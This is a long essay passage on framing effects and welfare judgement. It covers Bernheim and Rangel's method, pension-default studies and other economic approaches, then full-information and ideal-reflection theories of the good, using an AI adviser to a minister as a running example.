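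Mandler points out that a complete ranking would be possible if we could compare the strength of a person's preferences across frames. We could then add up how much the person values each option in each frame, much as a utilitarian adds up the values of different people. Requiring unanimity across frames avoids such comparisons, but it leaves two options unranked whenever the person's preference between them changes with the frame.

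### Testing the method on pension defaults

How much P* leaves undecided depends on the case. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, applied P* to American workplace pensions. In a 401(k) plan, workers put part of their pay into a retirement account, and many employers add a matching contribution up to a limit. The default contribution rate strongly influences how much people save. The study used data from three companies, in chemicals, insurance and food, that had changed their default rates. All three matched contributions of up to 6% of pay.

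The simplest explanation for the influence of defaults is that changing the rate takes effort. But for this to explain the data, avoiding that effort would have to be worth more than $3,200 on average to a worker earning $40,000, excluding the 40% of workers who behave as if it takes no effort. Few people would turn down thousands of dollars to avoid filling in a form. Bernheim and colleagues therefore considered other explanations, including procrastination, inattention and anchoring, in which the default pulls people's idea of the right rate towards it.

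The method measures the effect of each default as an equivalent sum of money. Because P* can leave some options unranked, the result is an upper and a lower bound instead of a single figure. The distance between the bounds measures how much choices differ across frames.

If workers procrastinate and know it, they give more weight to the effort of changing their rate when they decide on the spot than when they decide in advance. The bounds from these two frames were generally less than half a percent of income apart, because the workers who changed their rate were mostly those for whom it took little effort, so the weight given to that effort hardly mattered. In both frames, the best default was 6%, the highest rate that the employers matched. But at the chemicals company, moving the default from zero to 6% was worth 0.99% of earnings in one frame and 2.29% in the other.

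If workers are inattentive, the bounds are much further apart, roughly 4.5% of income above and below the estimate for someone deciding in advance. But both bounds rise and fall together as the default changes, and both are highest when the default is 6%. So the best default is the same under every frame, even though estimates of how well off workers are under any given default differ. An overseer's adviser would often need only the best option to be the same across frames.

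Anchoring produced a very different result. In a simulation of the chemicals company without matching contributions, Bernheim and colleagues compared a default of zero with one of 15%. The higher default left workers worse off by 2.35% of income when judged by the choices they would make with the lowest anchor, but better off by 2.89% when judged by their choices with the highest. The researchers also proved that no default is unambiguously better than any other in a simplified version of the model, where changing the rate takes no effort. Each default is best when judged by the choices people make with the matching anchor, as in the minister's case with opposite rankings.

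The outer bounds hid much of this disagreement. For the same change, they moved by only −0.07% and +0.62% of income, because the study could evaluate different workers from different frames at each default. Someone looking only at the bounds might conclude that the default hardly mattered.

Bernheim and colleagues then judged every default from a single "neutral" frame in which no anchor influences the worker, such as a form that everyone must complete before starting the job. Judged this way, the default made little difference to workers overall. With matching contributions, a default of zero was worse than the best one by 0.39% of earnings at the chemicals company, 0.15% at the insurance company and 0.22% at the food company. Since higher defaults also cost employers and the government money, they concluded that the best default for society would be zero. But no worker in the data chose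 under this frame. The researchers modelled it by setting the anchoring effect to zero, and they acknowledge that justifying this would take a better understanding of anchoring.

Across all the theories and perspectives, they found that "virtually any default contribution rate may be optimal". They consider anchoring the most plausible explanation because it fits the data slightly better and brings the estimated average cost of changing the rate down to a believable $54. But unless we exclude some frames, P* also leaves the most comparisons unresolved under anchoring.

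### A ranking that depends on the admitted frames

Admitting another frame can remove comparisons from P* but never add any. Excluding a frame has the reverse effect, provided the remaining situations still cover the same options. For the minister, Frames 1 and 2 together rank both programmes above having none. Adding Frame 3 removes both comparisons. If we then exclude Frame 1, P* ranks the gamble above the certain programme, because the minister prefers the gamble under both remaining frames. If we also exclude Frame 3, only the "die" wording remains, and P* becomes a complete ranking.

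Bernheim and Rangel would exclude situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, and they accept that if the domain covered every conceivable situation, people's choices might be too inconsistent to be useful. But P* cannot be used to identify which situations to exclude, because it takes the domain as given. If an AI told the minister's colleagues only that the minister unambiguously prefers the gamble, they would not know that the AI had left out the "saved" wording. They would need the list of admitted briefings to know what "unambiguously" meant.

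## Can one presentation be singled out as the one that counts?

The minister's conflict would end if only one briefing were allowed to count. But that briefing would be authoritative only if the reason for following it did not depend on which programme it favoured.

### Setting aside misunderstandings

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim revises the earlier method and gives a rule for choosing the welfare-relevant domain. The rule excludes choices people make because they misunderstand their options.

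In his main example, Norma likes bananas better than apples and apples better than pears. She must take one of two boxes without opening either first. The red box holds apples, and the yellow box holds pears. She looked inside both earlier but misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas, so she picks it. Her direct judgement, about which fruit she likes, is sound, but her indirect judgement, about which box will get her the fruit she likes, is wrong. Someone choosing for her should therefore ignore her choice and take the red box.

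Bernheim's test for a mistake has two parts. The person's view of the options must conflict with information available to them, which he calls characterisation failure. They must also be inclined to choose a different available option when they understand the situation. The second part is needed because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. If Norma chose the yellow box expecting bananas and it held pears, she would still have chosen correctly if she liked pears better than the apples in the other box.

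Bernheim's test avoids a circle in the usual definition of a mistake. Economists often define mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and then infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. The test relies instead on what people believe about their options, which a researcher can check with factual questions. Regret alone doesn't establish a mistake, because Norma may open the yellow box and wish she had picked the red one simply because she changed her mind. She has identified an error if she says she thought the yellow box contained bananas.

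A comprehension test can give us a reason to favor one presentation over another. An investment of $10 that grows by 6% a day pays about $24 after 15 days. Suppose someone would pay more for a plain promise of $24 in 15 days than for this investment, and fails a test on compound interest. We then have grounds to keep the price they put on the promise and set aside the price they put on the investment, because they understood only the promise. The same reasoning would apply if they had put the lower price on the promise.

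Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi used pairs of this kind to evaluate a course on compound interest. The course improved people's understanding and made them value the complicated investments more highly, which counteracted a common tendency to underestimate compound growth. But it did not improve their decisions overall, because the course's motivational rhetoric changed their behaviour, not its mathematics. An explanation that clears up a misunderstanding can therefore also sway the listener in other ways.

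The minister, who knows that both briefings describe the same programmes, would pass any factual test. Bernheim's rule therefore keeps both choices in the domain, and P* still doesn't rank the programmes.

Bernheim doubts that people have a complete ranking of outcomes. He thinks they weigh the different aspects of an outcome only when they have to choose, and that the context may affect the weights. If so, someone can make conflicting choices under two presentations without either being a mistake. He therefore criticises a study by Chetty, Looney and Kroft, which found that shoppers bought less when price tags included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till. The researchers took the choices made with tax-inclusive tags to reveal what shoppers really wanted. But their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax, and mentioning it on the tag might have made them think harder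 about what else they could do with the money. To exclude the choices made with ordinary tags, the researchers would have had to show that shoppers were not taking the tax into account.

Bernheim also thinks a choice would usually deserve deference if someone made it after understanding an expert's clear explanation of the consequences, given without a recommendation. In his example, Norman knows little about finance and saves nothing if left alone. After seeing advertisements with happy retirees on cruise ships, he would save 10% of his income. Neither choice reflects much understanding. Suppose he instead talks to such an expert, shows that he has understood, chooses to save 8%, and says he would rather save 10% than nothing. His informed preference for 10% over nothing justifies the advertisements, even though they taught him nothing.

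However, the expert still has to describe the consequences. One accurate explanation might emphasise how much more Norman could spend in retirement, and another how much less he could spend now. If he understood both but chose 8% after the first and 4% after the second, both conversations would pass Bernheim's test. An adviser who recommends nothing can prevent misunderstandings without settling how Norman should weigh the present against the future.

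### Learning from people who ignore the frame

Another approach is to study people whose choices do not depend on the frame. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) gives the example of a company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. Suppose 40% of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

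- A customer's preference does not depend on the default.
- The customers who face each default are alike, as they would be if the company assigned defaults at random.
- Customers who would choose the same option under both defaults prefer that option.
- A default may pull customers towards itself but never pushes anyone away.

Under the opt-in policy, the 40% who give permission are going against the default. By the fourth assumption, they would also give permission if that were the default. Under the opt-out policy, the 35% who refuse are going against the default, so they would refuse under either policy. Since the two groups are alike, 40% of all customers would always give permission, 35% would always refuse, and the other 25% would follow the default. The company can therefore work out, without observing anyone under both policies, that 40/75, or about 53%, of the customers who choose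 consistently prefer to give permission.

The other 25% might prefer either option, so the share of all customers who prefer to give permission lies between 40% and 65%. Without the fourth assumption, the range widens to 5% to 100%. To narrow it, researchers need to know how people who follow the frame differ from people who don't. They might assume that people of the same age and education have the same preferences, whether or not they follow the frame. But people with more at stake may be more likely to override a default, and they may also want different things. In the pension data that Goldin and Reck examined, employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol.

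The method also shows that choosing the wording at random pulls the result towards 50%, because it counts the voters who follow the wording as evenly split. Suppose a referendum needs two-thirds of the vote to pass, and support is 55% under one wording and 75% under another. If half the voters see each wording, support will be 65% and the referendum will fail. But among voters who would vote the same way under both wordings, 55 out of every 80 are in favour, or about 69%, which is above the threshold.

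In the disease problem, the same reasoning implies that 22% of people would always choose the certain programme and 28% would always choose the gamble, so 56% of the consistent people prefer the gamble. We can't infer from this what a minister who switches prefers. An AI could assume that the minister would agree with similar people who don't switch, but it would then be following their judgement. Goldin and Reck note that anyone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no relevant preferences should consider only the consistent group. An AI with a single overseer who switches would then have no preference to follow.

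Consistent choices can also be mistaken. If impatience leads people to save too little whichever option is the default, the method will still record their choices as preferences.

### Can we work backwards from choices to the best frame?

If we knew exactly how each frame distorted people's choices, we might be able to remove the distortion. *Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer, 2015) examines when this is possible. A nudge changes how a choice is presented, without restricting the options, to help people choose better.

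They imagine a shopper choosing among four products, a, b, c and d, on a website that shows two products on each page. The shopper picks their favourite available product on the first page, and looks at the second page only if neither product on the first is available. If a and b are on the first page, the shopper's choices as availability varies reveal that they prefer a to b and c to d. If a and d are on the first page, the choices reveal that they prefer a to d and c to b. So a and c are both better than b and d, and the best first page shows a and c. We can identify this page without knowing whether the shopper prefers a or c.

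Now suppose that the shopper is satisfied with either of their two favourite products and takes whichever comes first in a list. The order always decides between these two, so however many choices we observe, we cannot tell which is better or which the website should list first. Benkert and Netzer prove more generally that, with enough data, we can identify the best frame if and only if we could also identify the person's whole ranking. When someone takes whichever of two options is the default, the data cannot even show that one default is worse than the other. We would have the same problem with a minister whose verdict always followed the wording.

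Even when the ranking can be learned, it may take an impractical number of observations. Two or three are enough in the website example, but in the worst cases the number grows with the number of possible rankings, and ten options can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways.

Benkert and Netzer assume that every possible ranking has at least one frame that does not distort it. They point out that this does not guarantee a frame that is neutral for everyone. For the shopper who takes the first satisfactory product, the non-distorting frame lists their favourite first, so we would have to know the shopper's preference before we could choose the frame that reveals it.

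The method also requires us to know which part of a person's behaviour is distortion. Bernheim illustrates the difficulty with a rule that gives each option two scores, s and u, and picks the option with the highest s among those whose u is high enough. If u measures how good an option is and s how noticeable it is, people take the most noticeable option that is good enough. If u measures noticeability and s quality, they take the best option they notice. Both interpretations predict the same choices but have different implications for what would make people better off.

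### Judging frames by how much they inform

Some frames make the facts harder to see. *Framing, Information, and Welfare* (Caplin and Martin, 2020) describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman in which people chose between two lotteries whose payouts depended on the colour of a marble. When the layout made it obvious that one lottery was never worse than the other, all 88 participants chose it. Tversky and Kahneman then hid this advantage by merging colours that paid the same amount, and 58% of another 124 people chose the worse lottery.

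Caplin and Martin propose a way to find the more informative frame even when the best option varies. In their illustration, employees choose between a cheap health plan and an expensive one. Sometimes the expensive plan offers better access to doctors, and sometimes the plans differ only in cost. The table gives the percentage who choose the cheap plan under each of two descriptions.

| Description | Plans differ only in cost | Expensive plan has better access |
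|---|---|---|
| Normal wording | 80% | 20% |
| Plain language | 90% | 70% |

Employees respond much more to the difference in access under the normal wording, although plain language looks better in the first column alone, where the cheap plan is clearly the right choice. We could reproduce the plain-language figures by randomly switching about 63% of the expensive choices made under the normal wording to cheap, and about 3% of the cheap choices to expensive. Random switching cannot add information about the plans, so choices under the normal wording must be at least as well informed. Caplin and Martin show that the normal wording is therefore better for any preferences consistent with the data. In this kind of setting, they can rank the two frames in two-thirds of the possible data sets that fit their model.

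This is a good reason to prefer one frame, because it does not require the researcher to decide how much access to doctors is worth. But Caplin and Martin assume that frames affect what people know about the options, but not how much they value the outcomes. The minister's two briefings convey the same facts, and the minister understands them. If the wording changes how much weight the minister gives to certain deaths, there is no difference in information for their method to detect.

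### Assuming that one frame is right

We might still suppose that one of the minister's frames is right, even if we can't tell which. *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Naik and Reck, 2024) develops this idea. Naik and Reck assume that everyone has a normative preference, which is a complete and consistent ranking of what they should choose. They also assume that people choose consistently within each frame, and that in at least one frame, called the normative frame, their choices match their normative preference. So the frame affects what people choose but not what they should choose.

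A planner who doesn't know which frame is normative can give each one a probability. The planner then picks the option with the highest expected value,

Σ ψ(θ)u(x, θ),

where ψ(θ) is the probability that frame θ is normative and u(x, θ) is the value of option x in that frame. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the minister values the programmes as follows.

| Frame | Certain programme | Gamble |
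|---|---|---|
| "Saved" | 10 | 6 |
| "Die" | 4 | 9 |

If the planner gives the "saved" frame a probability of 60%, the certain programme has a higher expected value than the gamble, 7.6 against 7.2. But the minister's choices within each frame do not determine how to compare values across frames. Doubling both numbers in the second row would leave the minister's choice in each frame unchanged and would give the gamble the higher expected value, 10.8 against 9.2. Naik and Reck acknowledge that they have not solved this problem, which they liken to comparing one person's welfare with another's.

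If the planner has no basis for choosing one set of probabilities, Naik and Reck suggest picking the option whose expected value is highest under the least favourable probabilities the planner finds plausible. If every set of probabilities is plausible, applying this rule to the original numbers selects the gamble, because its lowest value is 6 and the certain programme's is 4. The rule favours options whose values vary less between frames. It gives the planner a cautious way to act but does not reveal what the minister wants.

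Naik and Reck recognise that a planner who claims to know the normative frame faces the objection that people construct their preferences when they choose. They think it is easier to defend the assumption that such a frame exists but is unknown, and possibly unknowable. This weaker assumption still requires one of the frames under consideration to be right. But the minister's best judgement might give the two principles weights that neither wording produces, and finding the probability that each wording is normative would not identify those weights.

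### The inner rational agent

Many of these methods try to reconstruct what a person would prefer if framing did not influence them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this preference purification, and argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this model, the inner agent has consistent preferences that do not depend on context, and the shell distorts how they are expressed.

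Sugden developed the objection in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, and Thoma (2020) examines it in detail in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. Shoppers are more likely to buy food at eye level. The psychology of attention explains this well, because where the food sits affects which of its features people notice. It explains a purchase from the top shelf in the same way as a purchase from the middle one. Neither explanation involves a hidden capacity to form preferences that don't depend on the shelf, so psychology gives us no reason to believe in one.

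Sugden also argues that perfect reasoning would not remove the influence of context. Someone choosing lunch may care about taste, health and cost without an exact view of how to trade them off. Several choices may then be reasonable, and a perfect reasoner's choice between them could depend on the context. One might reply that a rational person should settle on one trade-off and stick to it, to avoid choices that leave them worse off overall. But if the perfect reasoner's choice of trade-off is arbitrary, there is no reason to impose it on the real person, who has not made it.

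Thoma agrees that these arguments defeat any method that assumes a complete hidden ranking. The claim that people already have such a ranking is psychologically implausible, and the ranking they would have under better conditions may not reflect what they want now. For example, a person who knew everything might not want to read, but that is no reason to take away a curious person's books.

She argues that Bernheim and Rangel's method survives because it does not need such a ranking. On her interpretation, what matters is how well an option satisfies a person's direct desires, such as desires for tasty, healthy and cheap food. If someone who understands the options always chooses x over y, that is good evidence that x satisfies their desires better. If their choice depends on the context, we should conclude that their desires are too imprecise to settle which option is better. This does not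 require treating either choice as a mistake or assuming an inner agent who knows the answer. *The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to save preference purification itself by appealing to coherence among a person's attitudes, without assuming an inner process of perfect reasoning. But the minister could make their attitudes coherent by approving either programme.

Thoma's defence seems successful, but it works by giving up the search for a single correct frame. If the minister's desires do not determine how to weigh a risk of total failure against certain deaths, there is no settled preference for a better briefing to reveal. She still worries about cases where Bernheim's rule overrules a choice. She asks why, if we let people decide what is good for them even when they are wrong, we should overrule them when they are wrong about how to get it.

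### Approval after the fact

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say that their proposals should make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". The people affected decide whether the nudge helped them, but their judgment may depend on which nudge they received, so this standard may not avoid the problem of choosing a frame.

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, distinguishes cases where people already know what they want, cases where they lack self-control, and cases where they would be content with the results of more than one nudge. A nudge such as a navigation device can help a driver who already knows where they want to go, and the driver can judge whether it worked.

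The last kind of case is harder. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose employer automatically enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She prefers this plan and has no interest in switching. Had her employer enrolled her in a different plan, she would have been content with that one. Each default passes the test if we ask Mary afterwards, so the employer cannot use the test to choose between them. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), a summary of the debate, explains Sugden's objection that if people's preferences depend on the context, we can't use those preferences to decide which context to put them in.

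The test can still rule out some nudges. If Mary would be content with the cheap plan but would regret the other one, her employer has a reason to choose the cheap plan. That reason is not decisive, because one nudge might produce more approval by changing her standards more. An AI that asked the minister to rate each decision a month later would face the same difficulty. The minister might be satisfied with the certain programme after reading about lives saved, and equally satisfied with the gamble after reading about deaths. The AI could learn from high ratings that the minister did not regret the decision, but not whether it had chosen the right briefing.

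We could instead ask Mary before she is enrolled, when neither default has influenced her. But she might have no preference yet, and we would have to describe the plans to her in order to ask.

### Is an active choice neutral?

Removing the default seems to be the most direct way to avoid its influence. An active choice, such as the compulsory form in the pension study, requires people to select an option themselves. Whatever they select, we have a reason to trust the choice, because they cannot end up with an option merely by doing nothing.

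Whether this makes the form authoritative depends on why people stick with defaults. Naik and Reck observe that active choices reveal normative preferences if we treat attraction to the status quo as a bias. Treating it as a bias is plausible for a worker who never opened the letter about pensions. It is less plausible for someone who values continuity, or who reasonably takes the default as advice from an employer who knows more about pensions. An active choice gives the first of these people less of what they value and the second less information.

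It also leaves other frames in place. A form has to list the options in some order and describe them in some words, and people may choose hastily because they have to finish it. Bernheim suggests that researchers could sometimes eliminate such effects through design, for instance by placing two options diagonally on a screen and adjusting their positions until neither has an advantage. This might balance the result for a group without removing the effect on individuals. If 10% of people always picked the upper option and another 10% always picked the lower one, swapping the positions would leave the totals unchanged but reverse the choices of 20% of people.

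The difference between defaults and wording matters more for the minister. An AI could remove the default by requiring the minister to choose actively, but it would still have to word the briefing, and that wording could produce either verdict.

### Where the value judgement enters

All of these approaches rely on a value judgement, although not always to select a frame. The table shows where each one does so.

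| Approach | How it gets a verdict | The judgement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim | Excludes choices based on misunderstanding | People's ends deserve deference, but their mistakes about means do not |
| Goldin and Reck | Uses people who choose consistently | Consistent choices show what is good for people, and can guide decisions for others |
| Benkert and Netzer | Reverses the distortion caused by frames | One part of behaviour is preference and the rest is error |
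| Caplin and Martin | Prefers the frame under which choices are better informed | Frames may change beliefs but not what matters to a person |
| Naik and Reck | Gives weight to each frame that might be normative | How likely each frame is to be right, and how to compare values across frames |
| Approval afterwards | Asks people to assess the result | The later judgement counts for more than the earlier one |
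| Active choice | Removes the default | An attachment to the default is not a reason to keep it |

Some of these judgements are easy to accept. Even without knowing whether Norma prefers apples or pears, almost everyone would agree that her false belief about the yellow box should not decide which fruit she gets. A similar reason supports correcting a minister who thinks that the programme with the certain outcome saves all 600 people.

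Once the minister understands both programmes, there is no neutral reason to treat either wording as the one that counts. Someone could favour the "saved" wording because it draws attention to the danger of saving nobody, or the "die" wording because it draws attention to the people who are certain to die. But to choose between these reasons, they would have to decide which consideration matters more, and that is the question the AI was supposed to put to the minister.

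## Would full information or ideal reflection settle the verdict?

Perhaps the minister could settle that question by learning more and thinking harder. Many philosophers have defined what is good for a person as, roughly, whatever the person would want if they knew the relevant facts. If these philosophers are right, a presentation that included every relevant fact would have authority, because it would lead people to want what is good for them.

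*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two examples of the idea's appeal. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Someone else has never tasted pineapple and has no desire to, but would love it. In both cases, what the person would want if they knew more seems a better guide than what they want now.

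### Desires that survive the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt turned this idea into a test in his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. A person repeatedly brings to mind the facts relevant to one of their desires, as vividly as possible and at times when the facts could make a difference. A smoker, for example, might picture a damaged lung every time they reached for a cigarette. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy. A desire is rational if it would survive the process and irrational if it would fade. The process relies only on facts and logic, so nobody has to decide beforehand which desires are good.

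The result depends on how the person's mind works. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, quotes Brandt's explanation that a desire is irrational only to the extent that "repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". A craving so deeply ingrained that no fact could weaken it would therefore pass. Piper also observes, in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, that the test has built-in values, favouring thinking over intuition and emotion, and self-scrutiny over spontaneity. Piper doesn't object to this, because rational discussion is impossible without some such commitment. But someone who trusted their first reactions more than their rehearsed ones would have designed a different test.

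In a 1988 paper on Brandt's definition of "good", David Velleman objected that the same facts can be represented in different ways, with different effects on desire. The minister could think of the certain programme's outcome as 200 people going home to their families or as 400 funerals. Both images are accurate and vivid. Repeating the first might strengthen the minister's desire for the programme and repeating the second might weaken it, yet either would satisfy an instruction to face the facts. The objection applies to private thought as much as to briefings, so the minister would still face it without the adviser.

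The minister could picture both the homecomings and the funerals, but would still have to decide how much attention to give each. If every person gets equal attention, the funerals get twice as much as the homecomings. If the two groups get equal attention, each survivor gets twice as much as each of the dead. Both rules seem even-handed, but they could lead to different verdicts.

A defender of Brandt could make the test stricter, so that a desire is rational only if it would survive every accurate and vivid representation of the facts. This removes the need to choose a representation, but it lets any single representation disqualify a desire, much as a single frame can block a ranking under Bernheim and Rangel's unanimity rule. If one image could extinguish the minister's desire for the certain programme and another could extinguish the desire for the gamble, neither desire would count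 as rational.

### Taking advice from a better-informed self

Knowing more can change people so much that what they want for themselves no longer suits the person they used to be. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) gives the example of a labourer with little education. A fully informed version of him would have experienced the joy of proving complicated theorems, and might want to spend the day on mathematics. That desire is little evidence of what would be good for the labourer.

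Peter Railton's version of the theory tries to avoid this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. A person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The labourer's informed self can take into account that the labourer has never studied mathematics, and want something else for him.

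Shemmer objects that the adviser needs some standard for adapting the advice. If the informed self wants leisure for himself and hard work for the labourer, this might only show that he has a perverse wish to see the labourer suffer. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory is supposed to define what is good for someone.

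In another of Shemmer's cases, the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require, and wants the actual person to convert too. From the actual person's point of view, this would be unreasonable. The case also suggests that two equally well-informed versions of the same person could give opposite advice if only one had converted.

In papers from 1994 and 1995, Sobel, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb doubted that anyone could be informed enough to do the adviser's job. Knowing what a life is like may require living it, and the adviser has to compare many possible lives. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer Gwern, distinguishes two ways Sobel imagined the adviser might do this.

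In the serial version, the adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all, so earlier lives affect what later ones are like. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who remembers many kisses can no longer find out what a particular kiss would be like for a person who had never been kissed. Changing the order of the lives only changes which kiss the adviser experiences as a first kiss.

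In the amnesia version, the adviser forgets each life before starting the next. Earlier lives then don't affect how the adviser experiences later ones, but the adviser may rank the lives differently at different times. Combining these rankings into one would require a rule that needs its own justification.

Rosati argued that the problem goes deeper than memory. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) explains the argument by comparing a choice of ice cream with a choice of life. Eating liquorice ice cream instead of peach doesn't change a person's tastes. But choosing between a life spent caring how other people feel and one of "resolute obtuseness" will either develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. To appreciate either life fully, one normally has to be a particular sort of person already. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change so completely from one to the other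 that no independent personality would remain to prefer either.

Loeb objected that learning enough to judge could take many lifetimes, and that the adviser's judgements might keep changing as more information came in, in which case the verdict would depend on when the adviser stopped learning. We could limit the information to the science of the person's own day, but then what was good for someone would depend on how much scientists knew at the time.

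Defenders have replied that these objections demand too much. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues against Rosati that a full-information theory can allow for a person's ideals about who to become by counting those ideals among their motives. Gwern describes two other replies. Anton Tupa thinks an adviser could judge a life from facts about it, without living it. Stephen Campbell would compare lives in pairs and accept an accurate but imprecise ranking. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that an ideal adviser is hard to imagine, and suggests that a theory requiring people to know as much as they are capable of knowing would avoid the objection.

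These replies seem adequate for easy comparisons. A reader of Gwern's summary points out that we can tell a day with a good book is better than a day of being beaten up by angry baboons. The replies are less helpful when two options are close, because a small change in the adviser's memory or sensibility could reverse the ranking. If the minister's adviser had lived through the epidemic as each of the 600 people in turn, the last of those experiences would still have to be somebody's recovery or somebody's death, and which one it was could affect the ranking.

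### The case for idealising

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks desires determine what is good should want to improve those desires first. We change a watch's battery because we want the watch to show the right time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to fix it. Similarly, if wanting something makes it good for a person, their uninformed desires seem able to make things good for them just as their informed ones do.

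Sobel offers the best answer to this challenge. He argues that a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing as it is. Information makes desires more truly about their objects, and someone who thinks desires determine what is good has a reason to care about that.

Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the first. They can justify every precaution without knowing which flavour the person will prefer, and this kind of reason makes a presentation authoritative.

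The argument supports giving the minister full information, but it doesn't support any particular way of presenting it. Varying the order works for ice cream because toothpaste interferes with a flavour that the taster could otherwise perceive accurately. But a minister who understands both programmes and still chooses differently under the two wordings doesn't misperceive either one, so in Sobel's terms, each of the conflicting desires is for a programme as it really is.

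### What makes a procedure ideal?

An idealisation procedure is a specified way of improving someone's information, reasoning or circumstances before asking what they value. Examples include giving them full information or a thousand years of calm discussion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined three ways of singling out the procedure whose result decides what is valuable for a person. Some procedures clearly don't qualify, since a brain surgeon could rewire anybody to value eating bricks.

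One approach is to justify a procedure without relying on the person's attitudes. Carlsmith finds full information the most attractive candidate, because someone who knows everything has nothing left to learn about the world. But he imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert them too. If ideal reflection includes reading the book, the altruist's ideal self may be an egoist. The altruist would see this change as brainwashing, while a reader who had finished the book would see it as insight.

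Full information also leaves conflicts between basic values unresolved. If the minister cannot work out from some of the facts how much a risk of total failure matters compared with certain deaths, it is unclear how knowing the rest would help. We could add requirements such as vivid imagination, empathy or calm, but each needs a defence. For example, someone who thinks they see what matters most clearly when angry or grieving could reject the common advice to make decisions when calm.

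We could borrow standards, such as simplicity, from subjects where we can check the answers. Scientists value simple theories partly because such theories have often turned out to be true. But if there is no independent truth about what to value, simple sets of values have no such record.

Carlsmith's alternative is to use whichever procedure the person already favours. This respects the person's own standards, but they may also be torn about procedures. The minister might trust calm analysis on some days and compassion on others. Telling the minister to use the best procedure is like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to vote using the best one.

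Relying on current attitudes also makes it impossible for someone to be wrong about how to reflect. A person who wanted to settle their beliefs early and never hear another argument would be right by definition. This reliance also gives preferences about procedures authority over all the person's other preferences. Yet someone who learns that their favourite method of reflection would make them give up something they cherish might reasonably conclude that the method is flawed.

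The remaining approach is to ask which procedure the person would choose if they were idealised. This is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what the idealised person would choose. We could settle for a procedure that the person would endorse after going through it, but many procedures would pass this test. Successful brainwashing probably would, because its victims would be convinced that it had shown them the truth. A minister who reflected after reading the "saved" briefing might endorse it for drawing attention to the danger of saving nobody. If the same minister had read the "die" briefing instead, they might endorse that one for making the deaths clear.

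A more modest proposal is to improve people in small steps, with each version of the person approving the next. The tired minister agrees to sleep before deciding, and the rested minister chooses whom to consult. This offers some protection against brainwashing, because the person has to agree to each change before it happens. It seems reasonable for the early steps, when the faults are obvious. But an early step can alter the balance between a person's conflicting desires, and so change which later steps they approve.

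Ideal reflection also has no obvious stopping point. A hundred copies of a person thinking for a billion years might find mistakes that ten copies thinking for a thousand years had missed. Carlsmith concludes that it is better to think of our hypothetical selves as advisers. We can choose to defer to them, but we aren't obliged to value something now just because we would value it under certain conditions.

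### An adviser built to be value-neutral

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor describes an unusually favourable place to reflect. A person stays in comfortable surroundings for as long as they want. A well-intentioned, superintelligent AI, programmed to give value-neutral advice, answers their questions. They can also run experiments on simulated copies of themselves, for example to find out whether they would have different values if they had read Derek Parfit, Peter Singer and the blog LessWrong in a different order.

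Even here, Gloor says, the AI's reasoning would contain "free parameters", settings that the instructions leave open, which would influence both its advice and its wording. If the minister asked this AI what to consider, the instruction to be neutral would not determine whether it mentioned the survivors or the dead first, which analogy it used, or when it stopped. Gloor doubts that complete neutrality is possible, because nobody can do philosophy without some method, so the adviser must already be committed to one.

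The surroundings can also influence the result. A person who reflects alone for years may become lonely, but any companions they bring will affect what they think. Gloor's retreat pauses the outside world. Some people commit to a cause because they feel desperate about urgent problems, and they might never do so where nothing is urgent.

The simulated copies would help because the minister could have one reflect on the "saved" briefing and another on the "die" briefing, for years if necessary, and compare their conclusions. If the copies agreed, the minister would have good evidence that the wording didn't matter. If they disagreed, the minister would have to decide which copy to trust, and the order in which the minister read their reports could affect that decision.

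Persistent disagreement might mean that the minister's values are under-defined. On Gloor's definition, a person's values are under-defined if knowing everything about their beliefs and psychology still wouldn't identify a unique set of values as theirs. Values can be under-defined to different degrees. A minister with under-defined values lacks the definite view that a merely uncertain minister might uncover through more reflection.

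It can be hard for a person to tell that their values are under-defined. If they reflected for a long time and remained undecided, that would be a clue. But they might instead reach a firm conviction every time, and a different one depending on how the reflection went. They would then discover the problem only by comparing their attempts.

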